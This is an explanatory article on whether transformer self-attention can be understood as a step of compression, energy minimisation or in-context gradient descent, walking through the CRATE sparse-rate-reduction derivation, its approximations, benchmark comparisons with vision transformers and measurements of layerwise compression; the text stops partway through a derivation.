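# Self-attention as compression or optimisation, and whether this explains what trained models compute

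## What does a self-attention layer do, and what would explain it?

Self-attention updates the vector for each piece of a neural network's input with a weighted sum of information from the other pieces. It is the central part of the transformer, the network design that most large language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The formula for self-attention fits on one line, but it is much less clear what the arithmetic achieves in a working model, because training sets the numbers inside it rather than a programmer. Several groups of theorists have proposed that an attention layer is a step of some procedure mathematicians already understand: compressing data, lowering the value of a function, or fitting a small model to examples. Judging these proposals requires the formula, some background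 on optimisation and compression, and a clear idea of what would count as evidence.

### Tokens, layers and the residual connection

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. (Image models cut a picture into patches.) It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the 2017 transformer, these vectors had 512 entries. A stack of layers then revises the token vectors in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. After the last layer, a final matrix and a normalising function turn the representations into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from input to output with all the learned numbers, called weights, held fixed.

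Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than replacing that vector. This is called a residual connection. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the running total as a communication channel, in which whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it.

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention comes first and is the only part that moves information between tokens. A small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately.

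### The attention formula

Write $x_i$ for the representation of token $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It turns the resulting scores into weights and uses the weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, converts the average into the correction:

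$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The expression for $a_{ij}$ is the softmax function. It makes the weights for each token positive and makes them add up to one, so $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. The number $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything. Much of the theory drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. This simpler version, called linear attention, allows exact solutions that the full formula does not.

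Language models add a causal mask, which sets the score for every later token to minus infinity so that the softmax gives it a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input. Most models also run several attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and add up their corrections. The 2017 transformer had eight heads per layer.

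For example, take two tokens, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. Suppose the query matrix swaps the two coordinates and doubles them, and the other three matrices leave every vector unchanged. The query of token 2 is then $(2, 0)$, and its dot products with the two keys are 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives scores of 1.41 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The weighted sum of the values is $(0.80, 0.20)$. Adding this to $x_2$ gives token 2 the new representation $(0.80, 1.20)$, which includes 80% of token 1's vector. The causal mask lets token 1 attend only to itself, so it becomes $(2, 0)$.

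If we change only the output matrix, so that it flips the sign of every vector, token 2 still attends to token 1 with the same weight, but its new representation is $(-0.80, 0.80)$. The layer has moved it away from token 1's original position. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes from them and how it writes the result. Any theory that treats a layer as a step of a known procedure has to constrain both pairs of matrices, since flipping a sign can turn a step that lowers an objective into one that raises it.

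Real layers also normalise, which means rescaling each vector to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues did this after adding the correction. The common form today, which *Topological Steering* (2026) sets out, normalises the input to each part instead:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_i)).$$

Here LN is the normalisation, and in the original design the MLP computes $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) treats normalisation as a projection onto a sphere, so its placement affects the geometry. The representations themselves stay on the sphere when normalisation follows attention, but only the inputs to the attention formula do when it comes first. Theorists often leave out some of these parts. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under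 Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) analyses attention with no MLP, residual connection or normalisation, and Elhage and colleagues mostly study models without MLPs. These omissions make exact results possible, but the results then apply to simpler models than the ones people use.

One can study a very small model by looking at its vectors directly, without a general theory. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer whose vectors have only two entries. The model read strings of numbers and plus signs, and after each plus sign it had to output the most recent even number. Over 20,000 training steps, its error rate at those positions fell from about 90% to nearly zero. Because the vectors are two-dimensional, the researchers could plot the solution. The queries for the plus sign sat close to the keys for even numbers and far from the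 keys for odd ones, and the position vectors lined up in order, which allowed the layer to favour recent tokens. Vectors with thousands of entries can't be plotted directly in this way, which is part of the appeal of a general account of attention.

### Gradient descent

An objective is a function that assigns a number to some adjustable quantity, with lower numbers (by the convention here) meaning better. Its gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

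$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose someone wants to fit the rule $y = wx$ to a single example, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, using the squared error $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 6)^2$. At $w = 0$ the prediction is 0 and the error is 18. The gradient is $-12$, so a step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.2. The prediction rises to 2.4 and the error falls to 6.48. Further steps bring $w$ towards 3, the right answer. A step size of 0.6 would overshoot to $w = 7.2$ and raise the error to about 35, so following the gradient guarantees improvement only if the steps are small enough.

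Training by gradient descent adjusts a network's weights. The theories of attention instead concern the forward pass, during which the weights stay fixed and the token representations change. The residual connection adds a correction to each token's old vector, which has the same form as a gradient step. Any change to a vector can be written this way, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that attention is optimising anything. A theory makes a substantive claim when it names an objective and shows that the correction attention computes follows that objective's gradient, exactly or approximately.

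### Two different claims about compression

Compression means storing something in fewer bits. Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, allows exact recovery of the original. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG image, allows only approximate recovery, and the number of bits needed depends on how much error we accept. Suppose points are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, and we accept an error of up to 1/16 in each coordinate. We can divide each side into eight equal intervals and record which interval each coordinate falls in. Identifying one of eight intervals takes 3 bits, so each point takes 6. If the points all lie on one known horizontal line, we don't need to store their heights, and each point takes only 3 bits. A layer that moved scattered vectors onto a shared line would compress them in this sense, even though it wouldn't write any bits to a file.

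Discussions of language models often confuse this idea with the compression of text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and arithmetic coding can use those probabilities to compress a file. A token with probability 1/2 takes about 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes about 3. Standard training minimises the expected total number of bits, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text losslessly, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains. The paper also reports that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, could compress image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, if one ignores the enormous size of the model itself. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses the same equivalence to score language models by the number of bits they would need to encode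 a document.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, made the equivalence between prediction and compression precise for compressors that preserve order, meaning that inputs in dictionary order receive codewords in dictionary order. A next-token predictor whose loss is within $\delta$ bits of optimal can be turned into such a compressor within $\delta + 2$ bits of optimal, and such a compressor within $\delta$ bits of optimal yields a predictor within $\delta$ bits. The equivalence fails for compressors that don't preserve order, provided that certain functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert exist, as cryptographers widely believe.

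The theorem covers any efficiently computable predictor, including a network without attention or a table of word frequencies, so we cannot learn anything from it about how attention works.

The claim about attention is that a layer compresses its token representations. This compression is lossy and applies to vectors inside the network, so finding out whether a given model does it requires measurements inside that model. Neither claim implies the other, since a model might predict text very well while its layers spread the representations apart, or compress them tightly and predict badly. The two claims are easy to confuse. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) defends the claim about representations, but introduces it with a conjecture, credited to OpenAI researchers, that language models implicitly minimise the length of the shortest code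 that could generate their representations. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody can compute that length in general, and propose a computable measure instead.

A layer can compress its representations without the model losing track of the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard language models with randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different representations of the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same representation. This is compatible with lossy compression, because points on a line can all be different and still take few bits to store at a given error.

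### Three accounts, and how much each one claims

Under the compression account, attention layers reduce the number of bits needed to encode the token representations to within a given error. Under the energy account, they update the representations to lower a scalar function called the energy. The gradient-descent account concerns in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Under this account, attention layers fit an implicit model to those examples by gradient descent.

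The compression and optimisation accounts overlap, since a count of bits is a function whose value a layer might reduce. Yu and colleagues note that the output of an attention layer already has several competing interpretations. If one formula fits several interpretations, a good fit with any one of them is weak evidence for it.

Each account also has versions that differ greatly in strength, and much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

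The weakest version of the claim is that some choice of weights would make an attention layer carry out the procedure. Writing down the matrices and checking the algebra is enough to prove this, as *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) did for linear attention and a single gradient step. The proof shows what the architecture can express, but it gives no reason to think that training would produce those matrices.

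Alternatively, a designer can build the procedure in by making each layer one iteration of an optimisation algorithm. This is called unrolled optimisation, and Yu and colleagues used it to derive CRATE, a transformer-like network, from a compression objective. The derivation gives a reason for each operation, but it doesn't establish what the trained network does, because such derivations involve approximations and training still determines the weights. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the objective falls from layer to layer. Even if it does fall, that result applies to the designed network, and extending it to ordinary transformers takes separate evidence.

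The strongest version of the claim is that ordinary training produces a network that carries out the procedure, without anyone building it in. If the procedure is an optimisation algorithm, the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself runs an optimiser when used. Evidence for this version has to come from trained models. Researchers can compare the learned weights, or the outputs, with those of the proposed algorithm. They also need to test inputs on which rival algorithms would give different answers, because many procedures agree on easy cases. Von Oswald and colleagues distinguish what attention can compute from what trained models do compute in their section headings, writing that, on linear regression, linear attention "*can* emulate" gradient descent and trained transformers "*do* mimic" it.

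Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the networks in such experiments are trained on the same narrow family of problems they are tested on, while language models learn from natural text. They distinguish the hypothesis that suitable weights exist for a given task from the hypothesis that pretraining on text leads to gradient descent on any well-defined task. They think evidence for the first offers little support for the second.

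### What practitioners would want from an account

An account could be true of trained models and still be of little use. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say people would use trustworthy explanations of a model's internals to repair known faults, catch bad reasoning behind answers that look right, and anticipate failures. They argue that explanations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve these purposes. For accounts of attention, two tests cover most of these requirements.

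One test of an explanation is whether a researcher can use it to predict which internal changes, such as deleting a head or altering a matrix, will change the output, and how. An account compatible with every possible result of such an experiment explains nothing about the model. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cautions that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment does not automatically bring reliable control over the model's behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

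The other test is whether the account predicts how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The gradient-descent account makes such a prediction. A gradient step on a whole set of examples averages over them, so a model that takes such a step should give the same answer whatever the order of the examples in its prompt.

An attention pattern can predict what a model does without helping to cause it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings were consistent with two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, but they diverged on strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. Attention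 patterns on the familiar kind of string were enough to predict which rule a model would follow. Models with heads that tracked nesting violations usually applied the nesting rule, but disabling those heads showed that some of them had been suppressing it.

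## How can an attention layer be derived as a step of data compression?

The compression account begins with a formula for the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to within a given error. To build CRATE, Yu and colleagues took the gradient of such a formula, simplified it, and got an operation that closely resembles self-attention. Some of the steps from the formula to the network follow from the algebra, while others are choices that reduced the computation the network needs or made it easier to train. The strength of the account depends on which steps were derived and which were chosen.

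### The coding rate

Put the $N$ token representations side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows, one for each entry of a vector. The coding rate of the set is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\varepsilon^2}\, Z^\top Z\right).$$

Here $Z^\top Z$ is the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is the error we accept when we store a vector. The determinant (det) reduces a matrix to one number, which here grows with the volume the tokens occupy. With a base-2 logarithm, the result estimates the number of bits per token, assuming the tokens follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero.

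We can always find perpendicular directions along which the tokens' coordinates are uncorrelated. The coding rate is the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + v d/\varepsilon^2)$ over those directions, where $v$ is the tokens' average squared coordinate along each direction. Each term depends on the ratio of $v$ to $\varepsilon^2/d$, which is one coordinate's share of the allowed squared error. A direction in which every token has a coordinate of zero adds nothing to the coding rate.

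If four tokens lie at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the average squared coordinate is 1/2 in both directions and the allowed squared error per coordinate is 1/32. Each direction therefore takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 17$, or 2.04 bits, and the coding rate is 4.09 bits. If all four tokens instead lie on the horizontal axis, two at $(1,0)$ and two at $(-1,0)$, their lengths are the same, but the horizontal direction takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 33$, or 2.52 bits, and the vertical direction takes none. A layer that moved the tokens from the first arrangement to the second would cut the coding rate by more than a third.

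### Sparse rate reduction

A low coding rate can't be the only goal, because the rate is lowest when every token sits at zero and the representations carry no information. ReduNet, an earlier network that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, therefore maximised the coding rate of the whole dataset minus the coding rate within groups of related examples, so that the groups became compact but stayed far apart. Each layer of ReduNet was one step of gradient ascent on this difference. In the longer version of their paper, Yu and colleagues explain that these layers resembled those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. However, ReduNet needed to know which group each example belonged to, and its gradient took so much computation that researchers could only check the method on small datasets.

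CRATE replaces the known groups with learned subspaces. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. CRATE uses $K$ of them, each with $p$ dimensions, where $p$ is much smaller than $d$. The matrix $U_k$ has $p$ perpendicular columns of length one that span subspace $k$, and $U_k^\top Z$ gives the tokens' coordinates within it. Yu and colleagues assume that each token, on its own, should lie close to one of these subspaces and follow a Gaussian distribution inside it, and that different subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. They do not specify how the tokens of one image or sentence depend on each other, because those dependencies carry much of the information.

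The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise the average over the data of

$$R(Z) \;-\; R^c(Z) \;-\; \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0, \qquad R^c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^\top Z).$$

The first term rewards tokens that are spread out as a whole. The second, $R^c$, is the number of bits needed to encode the tokens subspace by subspace, with $p$ replacing $d$ in the formula, and the objective penalises it. The last term penalises each non-zero entry in $Z$ by $\lambda$. The objective includes this term because rotating all the tokens and subspaces together leaves the other two unchanged. It favours the rotation that lines up the subspaces with the coordinate axes, so that each token uses only a few coordinates.

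### From the gradient to an attention layer

Each CRATE layer works on the objective in two stages. An attention step lowers $R^c$, and a second step deals with the other two terms. Write $A_k = U_k^\top Z$ for the tokens' coordinates in subspace $k$, and $\gamma = p/(N\varepsilon^2)$. The gradient of the compression term is

$$\nabla R^c(Z) = \gamma \sum_{k} U_k A_k \left(I + \gamma A_k^\top A_k\right)^{-1}.$$

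Within each subspace, the gradient for a token matches the part of that token that a form of linear regression on the other tokens does not predict. A step against the gradient therefore shrinks that part.

Computing this exactly would require inverting a matrix for every subspace in every layer. Yu and colleagues instead keep the first two terms of a series, $(I + M)^{-1} \approx I - M$, which is the matrix version of $1/(1+m) \approx 1 - m$. This gives

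$$\nabla R^c(Z) \approx \gamma \sum_k U_k A_k \;-\; \gamma^2 \sum_k U_k A_k \left(A_k^\top A_k\right).$$

The matrix $A_k^\top A_k$ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens within subspace $k$, so it serves as the attention scores. At this stage, the formula describes linear attention.

The approximation is good only when $m$ is small. A direction with a given $m$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+m)$ bits to encode, so $m$ stays below 1 only in directions that take less than half a bit. For the four spread-out tokens above, with the horizontal axis as one of the subspaces, $m$ is 8. The exact formula multiplies the horizontal coordinates by 1/9, while the truncated series multiplies them by $-7$. The truncated gradient therefore has the wrong sign, and a step against it would push the tokens outwards. Researchers have since found that the derived step can raise the coding rate it was meant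 to lower.

The next change is to replace the scores $A_k^\top A_k$ with their softmax. Yu and colleagues argue that a token should be compressed using only tokens from its own subspace, and that the softmax turns similarities into a soft measure of membership. This is a sensible design choice, but it doesn't follow from the gradient, and they give no bound on the error it introduces. They also assume that the subspaces together account for nearly all of each token, so that $\sum_k U_k A_k \approx Z$. A descent step of size $\kappa$ then becomes

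$$Z \leftarrow (1 - \kappa\gamma)\, Z \;+\; \kappa\gamma^2 \sum_{k} U_k A_k\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(A_k^\top A_k\right).$$

This is multi-head attention with one head per subspace. The step shrinks each token slightly and then adds a weighted average of the tokens that resemble it in each subspace. The attention term has a plus sign because the minus sign in the descent step cancels the one in the series.

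Here the query, key and value matrices are all $U_k^\top$, and the output matrix is $U_k$ multiplied by a constant. Because the query and key matrices are the same, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ before the softmax always equals the score that $j$ gives $i$, so a head can only match tokens by similarity. A standard head has separate query and key matrices, so it can make one kind of token attend to a quite different kind. Yu and colleagues note that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had suggested making the three matrices equal, and they say their derivation confirms his suggestion mathematically. That seems too strong, because they chose the softmax rather than deriving it.

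### A sparse-coding step in place of the MLP

The second half of the layer should increase $R(Z)$ and reduce the number of non-zero entries. The gradient of $R(Z)$ involves another matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues avoid computing it. Instead, they use a learned $d \times d$ matrix $D$, called a dictionary, and look for new representations that have few non-zero entries and reproduce the old ones when multiplied by $D$. If the columns of $D$ are nearly perpendicular and of length one, multiplying by $D$ hardly changes the coding rate. The new representations then have about the same coding rate as the old ones, so the step only has to make them sparser.

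Counting non-zero entries makes for a hard optimisation problem, so the usual approach is to penalise the sum of their absolute values instead. With $Z'$ for the output of the attention step, the problem is to find a non-negative $Z$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert Z \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z' - DZ \rVert^2.$$

CRATE takes one step of a standard algorithm for this problem, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), starting from $Z'$:

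$$Z \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; Z' + \eta D^\top(Z' - DZ') - \eta\lambda\right).$$

The middle term is a gradient step of size $\eta$ that improves the reconstruction, and the last term subtracts a small constant from every entry. Any entry that falls below zero becomes zero. Yu and colleagues set $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the constant is 0.01. If $D$ were the identity matrix, a token at $(0.5, 0.005)$ would move to $(0.49, 0)$.

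Like the MLP in a standard transformer, this step processes each token separately and sets negative values to zero. But it uses one square matrix instead of the MLP's two, which are usually much larger, and this explains much of CRATE's smaller size. The argument for this step is also looser than the one for the attention step. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that posing the problem this way is "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". In an appendix they derive a similar step more carefully, assuming that the incoming tokens are exactly perpendicular to one another and have length one.

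### What the working network changes

The layer that Yu and colleagues train differs from the one they derive. The derivation multiplies the old representations by $1 - \kappa\gamma$ before adding the attention term, but the final architecture uses a coefficient of 1, as in an ordinary residual connection:

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \gamma \sum_{k} U_k A_k\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(A_k^\top A_k\right).$$

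No step size turns the derived formula into this one exactly. Setting $\kappa\gamma = 1$ gives the right attention term but removes the residual connection. Setting $\kappa\gamma = 1/2$ gives the two terms the right relative weight but halves both, and the normalisation before the sparse-coding step would remove that factor. The change is therefore less serious than it looks, although the paper doesn't discuss it.

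The output matrix is a bigger departure, because the code replaces $\gamma[U_1, \ldots, U_K]$ with a freely trainable matrix $W$. The longer paper's explanation is that this "largely speeds up the model training and optimization". But the derivation needs the output matrix to return each head's result to the subspace it came from, with a positive sign. $W$ is not constrained to do this, and a $W$ with the opposite sign would push similar tokens apart. $W$ also absorbs the accepted error $\varepsilon$, which the coding rate depends on, so $\varepsilon$ no longer appears in the network. The code doesn't force the columns of $U_k$ to be perpendicular either.

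Yu and colleagues tested the free matrix on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The Base version of CRATE scored 70.8% with the free matrix and 63.3% with the derived output matrix. Following the mathematics more closely in the sparse-coding step also lowered accuracy, from 70.8% with the default step to 68.6% with a more carefully derived one.

Even if every step worked perfectly, the whole network wouldn't be descending a single fixed objective. Each layer has its own $U_k$ and $D$, learned through ordinary training on a task such as classification. Since the subspaces change from layer to layer, so does the function each attention step is supposed to lower. In Yu and colleagues' account, training learns a model of the tokens at each layer, and the forward pass uses that model to compress them.

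### The link to denoising

Yu and colleagues offer a second route to the same operation. Suppose a clean token $z$ lies on one of the subspaces, and we observe $x = z + \sigma w$, where $w$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The guess at $z$ with the smallest average squared error is given by Tweedie's formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log q(x),$$

where $q$ is the probability density of noisy tokens. This is a gradient step towards more probable positions, and diffusion models, which generate images from noise, rely on the same idea. When the noise is weak and the subspaces meet a condition that balances their sizes and frequencies, the answer is approximately

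$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \approx \sum_k s_k\, U_k U_k^\top x, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\lVert U_1^\top x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \ldots, \frac{\lVert U_K^\top x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The formula projects the token onto every subspace and gives more weight to the subspaces that already contain most of it. For example, if the subspaces are the two axes of the plane and $\sigma = 0.3$, the horizontal axis gets a weight of 0.995 for a token at $(1, 0.2)$, and the token moves to about $(0.995, 0.001)$.

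This step only partly resembles attention. Its softmax compares subspaces, while the softmax in attention compares tokens, and the calculation involves only one token, so there are no others to attend to. Yu and colleagues call the difference in how the heads are combined minor, but it seems substantial for a layer meant to move information between tokens.

The longer paper has a theorem for many tokens. It assumes that each token is equally likely to belong to any of the subspaces, independently of the other tokens, that the noise is vanishingly small, and that the dimensions are in realistic proportions. Under these assumptions, a step against the gradient of $R^c$ moves each token towards its nearest subspace, so compression and denoising are equivalent. However, the theorem applies to the exact gradient, before the series is truncated and the softmax is introduced. Yu and colleagues also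 use the connection between compression and denoising to design a decoder, which runs the process in reverse to turn representations back into data. Its layers therefore subtract the attention term.

### Later derivations

Several later networks start from the same coding rate but derive their layers differently. The token statistics transformer, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids both the truncated series and the comparison of token pairs. Zhou and Yang (2026) explain how it works in *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*. Each head computes the average squared value $C_{ii}$ of every projected coordinate $i$ across the tokens. Summing $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + c\,C_{ii})$ over the coordinates, where $c$ depends on the accepted error, gives an upper bound on the coding rate within that head. The gradient of this bound is simple enough to use directly, and it shrinks each coordinate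 by an amount proportional to $c/(1 + c\,C_{ii})$, so coordinates with small $C_{ii}$ shrink the most. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas in standard attention it grows with the square of that number.

This derivation is more rigorous than CRATE's because the layer follows the exact gradient of a stated bound, provided that the assignment of tokens to heads stays fixed during the step. But the layer looks less like the attention in ordinary transformers, because it computes no scores between tokens. The practical version uses an independent output matrix, as CRATE does.

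The bound ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates both have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let $c = 1$. The bound gives 1 bit, as it would for uncorrelated coordinates, but the true value is 0.87 bits. Zhou and Yang keep the correlations within small groups of coordinates, which tightens the bound whenever those correlations aren't zero. With groups of two, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, rose from 86.42% to 86.81%, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a text dataset, fell from 326.09 to 318.91. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better. Both gains are small and come from single training runs, and the new version took longer to train. Zhou and Yang caution that a tighter bound doesn't guarantee better predictions, and they don't claim that a stack of separately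 learned layers descends one shared objective.

In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) drop the MLP and its replacement. They treat denoising as the layer's only purpose and stack attention steps with residual connections. Their theorem measures denoising by the ratio of the part of the tokens inside the correct subspace to the part outside it. If the subspaces are perpendicular and known, and the noise is weak enough, each layer multiplies this ratio by $1 + \eta\tau$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is a threshold on the attention weights. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$, ten layers would increase the ratio about 29-fold.

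The theorem depends on a modified softmax, which sets every weight below a threshold τ to zero and every weight above it to $\tau$. Since $\tau$ has to exceed one half and the weights for each token add up to one, at most one weight per token can remain nonzero. Under the theorem's conditions, that is the token's weight on itself. The proof therefore covers denoising each token separately, and it doesn't explain how attention between tokens helps. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use the ordinary softmax and learned subspaces.

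*PRISM* (Huang, 2026) splits the subspaces into two sets, one for signal and one for noise, and aims to raise the coding rate of the signal and lower that of the noise. The resulting layer adds an attention term for the signal and subtracts one for the noise, but CRATE's derivation would give the opposite signs for this objective. In CRATE, the attention term is positive because the layer descends the coding rate, and ascending it with the same truncated series would make the term negative. The subtraction may still be useful, even though the objective doesn't justify it. Huang also gives the two sets different position encodings, so that signal heads can follow long-range patterns and noise heads local ones. A PRISM model with 50 million parameters reached a lower loss on simple children's stories than a GPT-2 model with 22 million, but the difference in size makes it hard to credit the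 derivation for the improvement.

Language models raise a further difficulty because the coding rate of a set of tokens depends on all of them, including later tokens that the causal mask hides. For their language experiments, Yu and colleagues added the mask to the attention formula after deriving it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from the same research group, derives a causal version of CRATE. It also presents the compression account as a general theory of deep networks, covering convolutional networks as well as transformers.

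### Accuracy against standard transformers

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images, after training both on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
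| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE is 1.6 percentage points behind ViT. Yu and colleagues describe this as similar performance and note that CRATE improves consistently with size. But CRATE-Large, with more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base, scores only half a percentage point higher and is still just below the smallest ViT. More data helped much more than more parameters, with CRATE-Base reaching 79.5% after initial training on the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

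The gap is wider when the networks learn without labels. In one test, Yu and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing parts of images, then adapted them to CIFAR-100. A CRATE model with 44.6 million parameters scored 80.3%, against 83.0% for a ViT with 47.6 million and 87.0% for one with 143.8 million. In another test, they trained networks to produce matching representations for different crops of the same image, froze the networks, and fitted a linear classifier on top. CRATE-Base scored 67.4% on ImageNet, against 75.6% for a ViT of about the same size.

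Removing the MLP as well lowers accuracy further. Wang and colleagues report 71.7% on ImageNet for their attention-only network with 22 million parameters, after initial training on ImageNet-21K, compared with 79.5% for a CRATE model they list at 39 million. They also trained a version with ordinary attention, in which the query, key and value matrices can differ. Without the initial training on ImageNet-21K, this version reached 69.5% with 15 million parameters, while a ViT with 22 million reached 72.4%.

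Their language experiments come closest to isolating the effect of sharing one matrix. The networks had to predict the last word of passages from LAMBADA, a test that requires broad context. A network with ordinary attention, no MLP and 122 million parameters got 38% right, close to the 40% that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters got. With the shared matrix that the compression account calls for, a network with 102 million parameters got 25%, and enlarging it to 182 million raised the score only to 29%.

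## Do networks derived from compression really compress?

A network can classify images well without compressing anything, so accuracy doesn't show whether CRATE's layers compress tokens as Yu and colleagues derived them to do. Researchers can easily test this by putting the subspaces from a trained CRATE network into the formula for the coding rate. Yu and colleagues did this and found that trained networks compress their tokens from layer to layer. However, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* that the attention step on its own makes tokens less compressed.

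### Measurements on trained CRATE networks

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet. They then averaged, over 1,000 images, the compression term $R^c$ just after each attention step, computed with that layer's own subspaces, and the share of non-zero entries after each sparse-coding step. In CRATE-Small, both usually fell from one layer to the next. The share of non-zero entries rose at the last layer, which they attribute to the extra linear layer used for classification. Other sizes of CRATE behaved similarly, and networks with more layers tended to lower both quantities more effectively.

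The layers of an untrained CRATE-Base did not lower the two quantities effectively, but they became much better at it during training. The learned subspaces of CRATE-Tiny were nearly perpendicular to one another, as the derivation assumes. These results fit the view of Buchanan and colleagues that deep networks are optimisation algorithms that compress their data a little more at each step.

The evidence about the attention step itself is weaker. Between one measurement of $R^c$ and the next, the tokens pass through a sparse-coding step, a normalisation and another attention step, and the subspaces change. Suppose $R^c$ is 100 when the tokens enter a layer. Attention raises it to 110, the sparse-coding step cuts it to 90, and the next attention step raises it to 99. Measurements taken after each attention step would show a fall from 110 to 99, even though both steps raised $R^c$.

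Yu and colleagues also left out the third term of the objective, $R(Z)$, which rewards spread across the whole set of tokens. If the layers made all the tokens alike, $R^c$ would fall, but so would $R(Z)$, and the objective might not improve.

### Why the attention step can raise the coding rate

Hu and colleagues went back to the derivation. Write $m$ for the size of $\gamma A_k^\top A_k$ along one direction of a subspace. That direction adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+m)$ to $R^c$ (using natural logarithms, which changes only the units). Truncating the series for the gradient, as the derivation does, amounts to replacing this with

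$$\tfrac12 m - \tfrac14 m^2.$$

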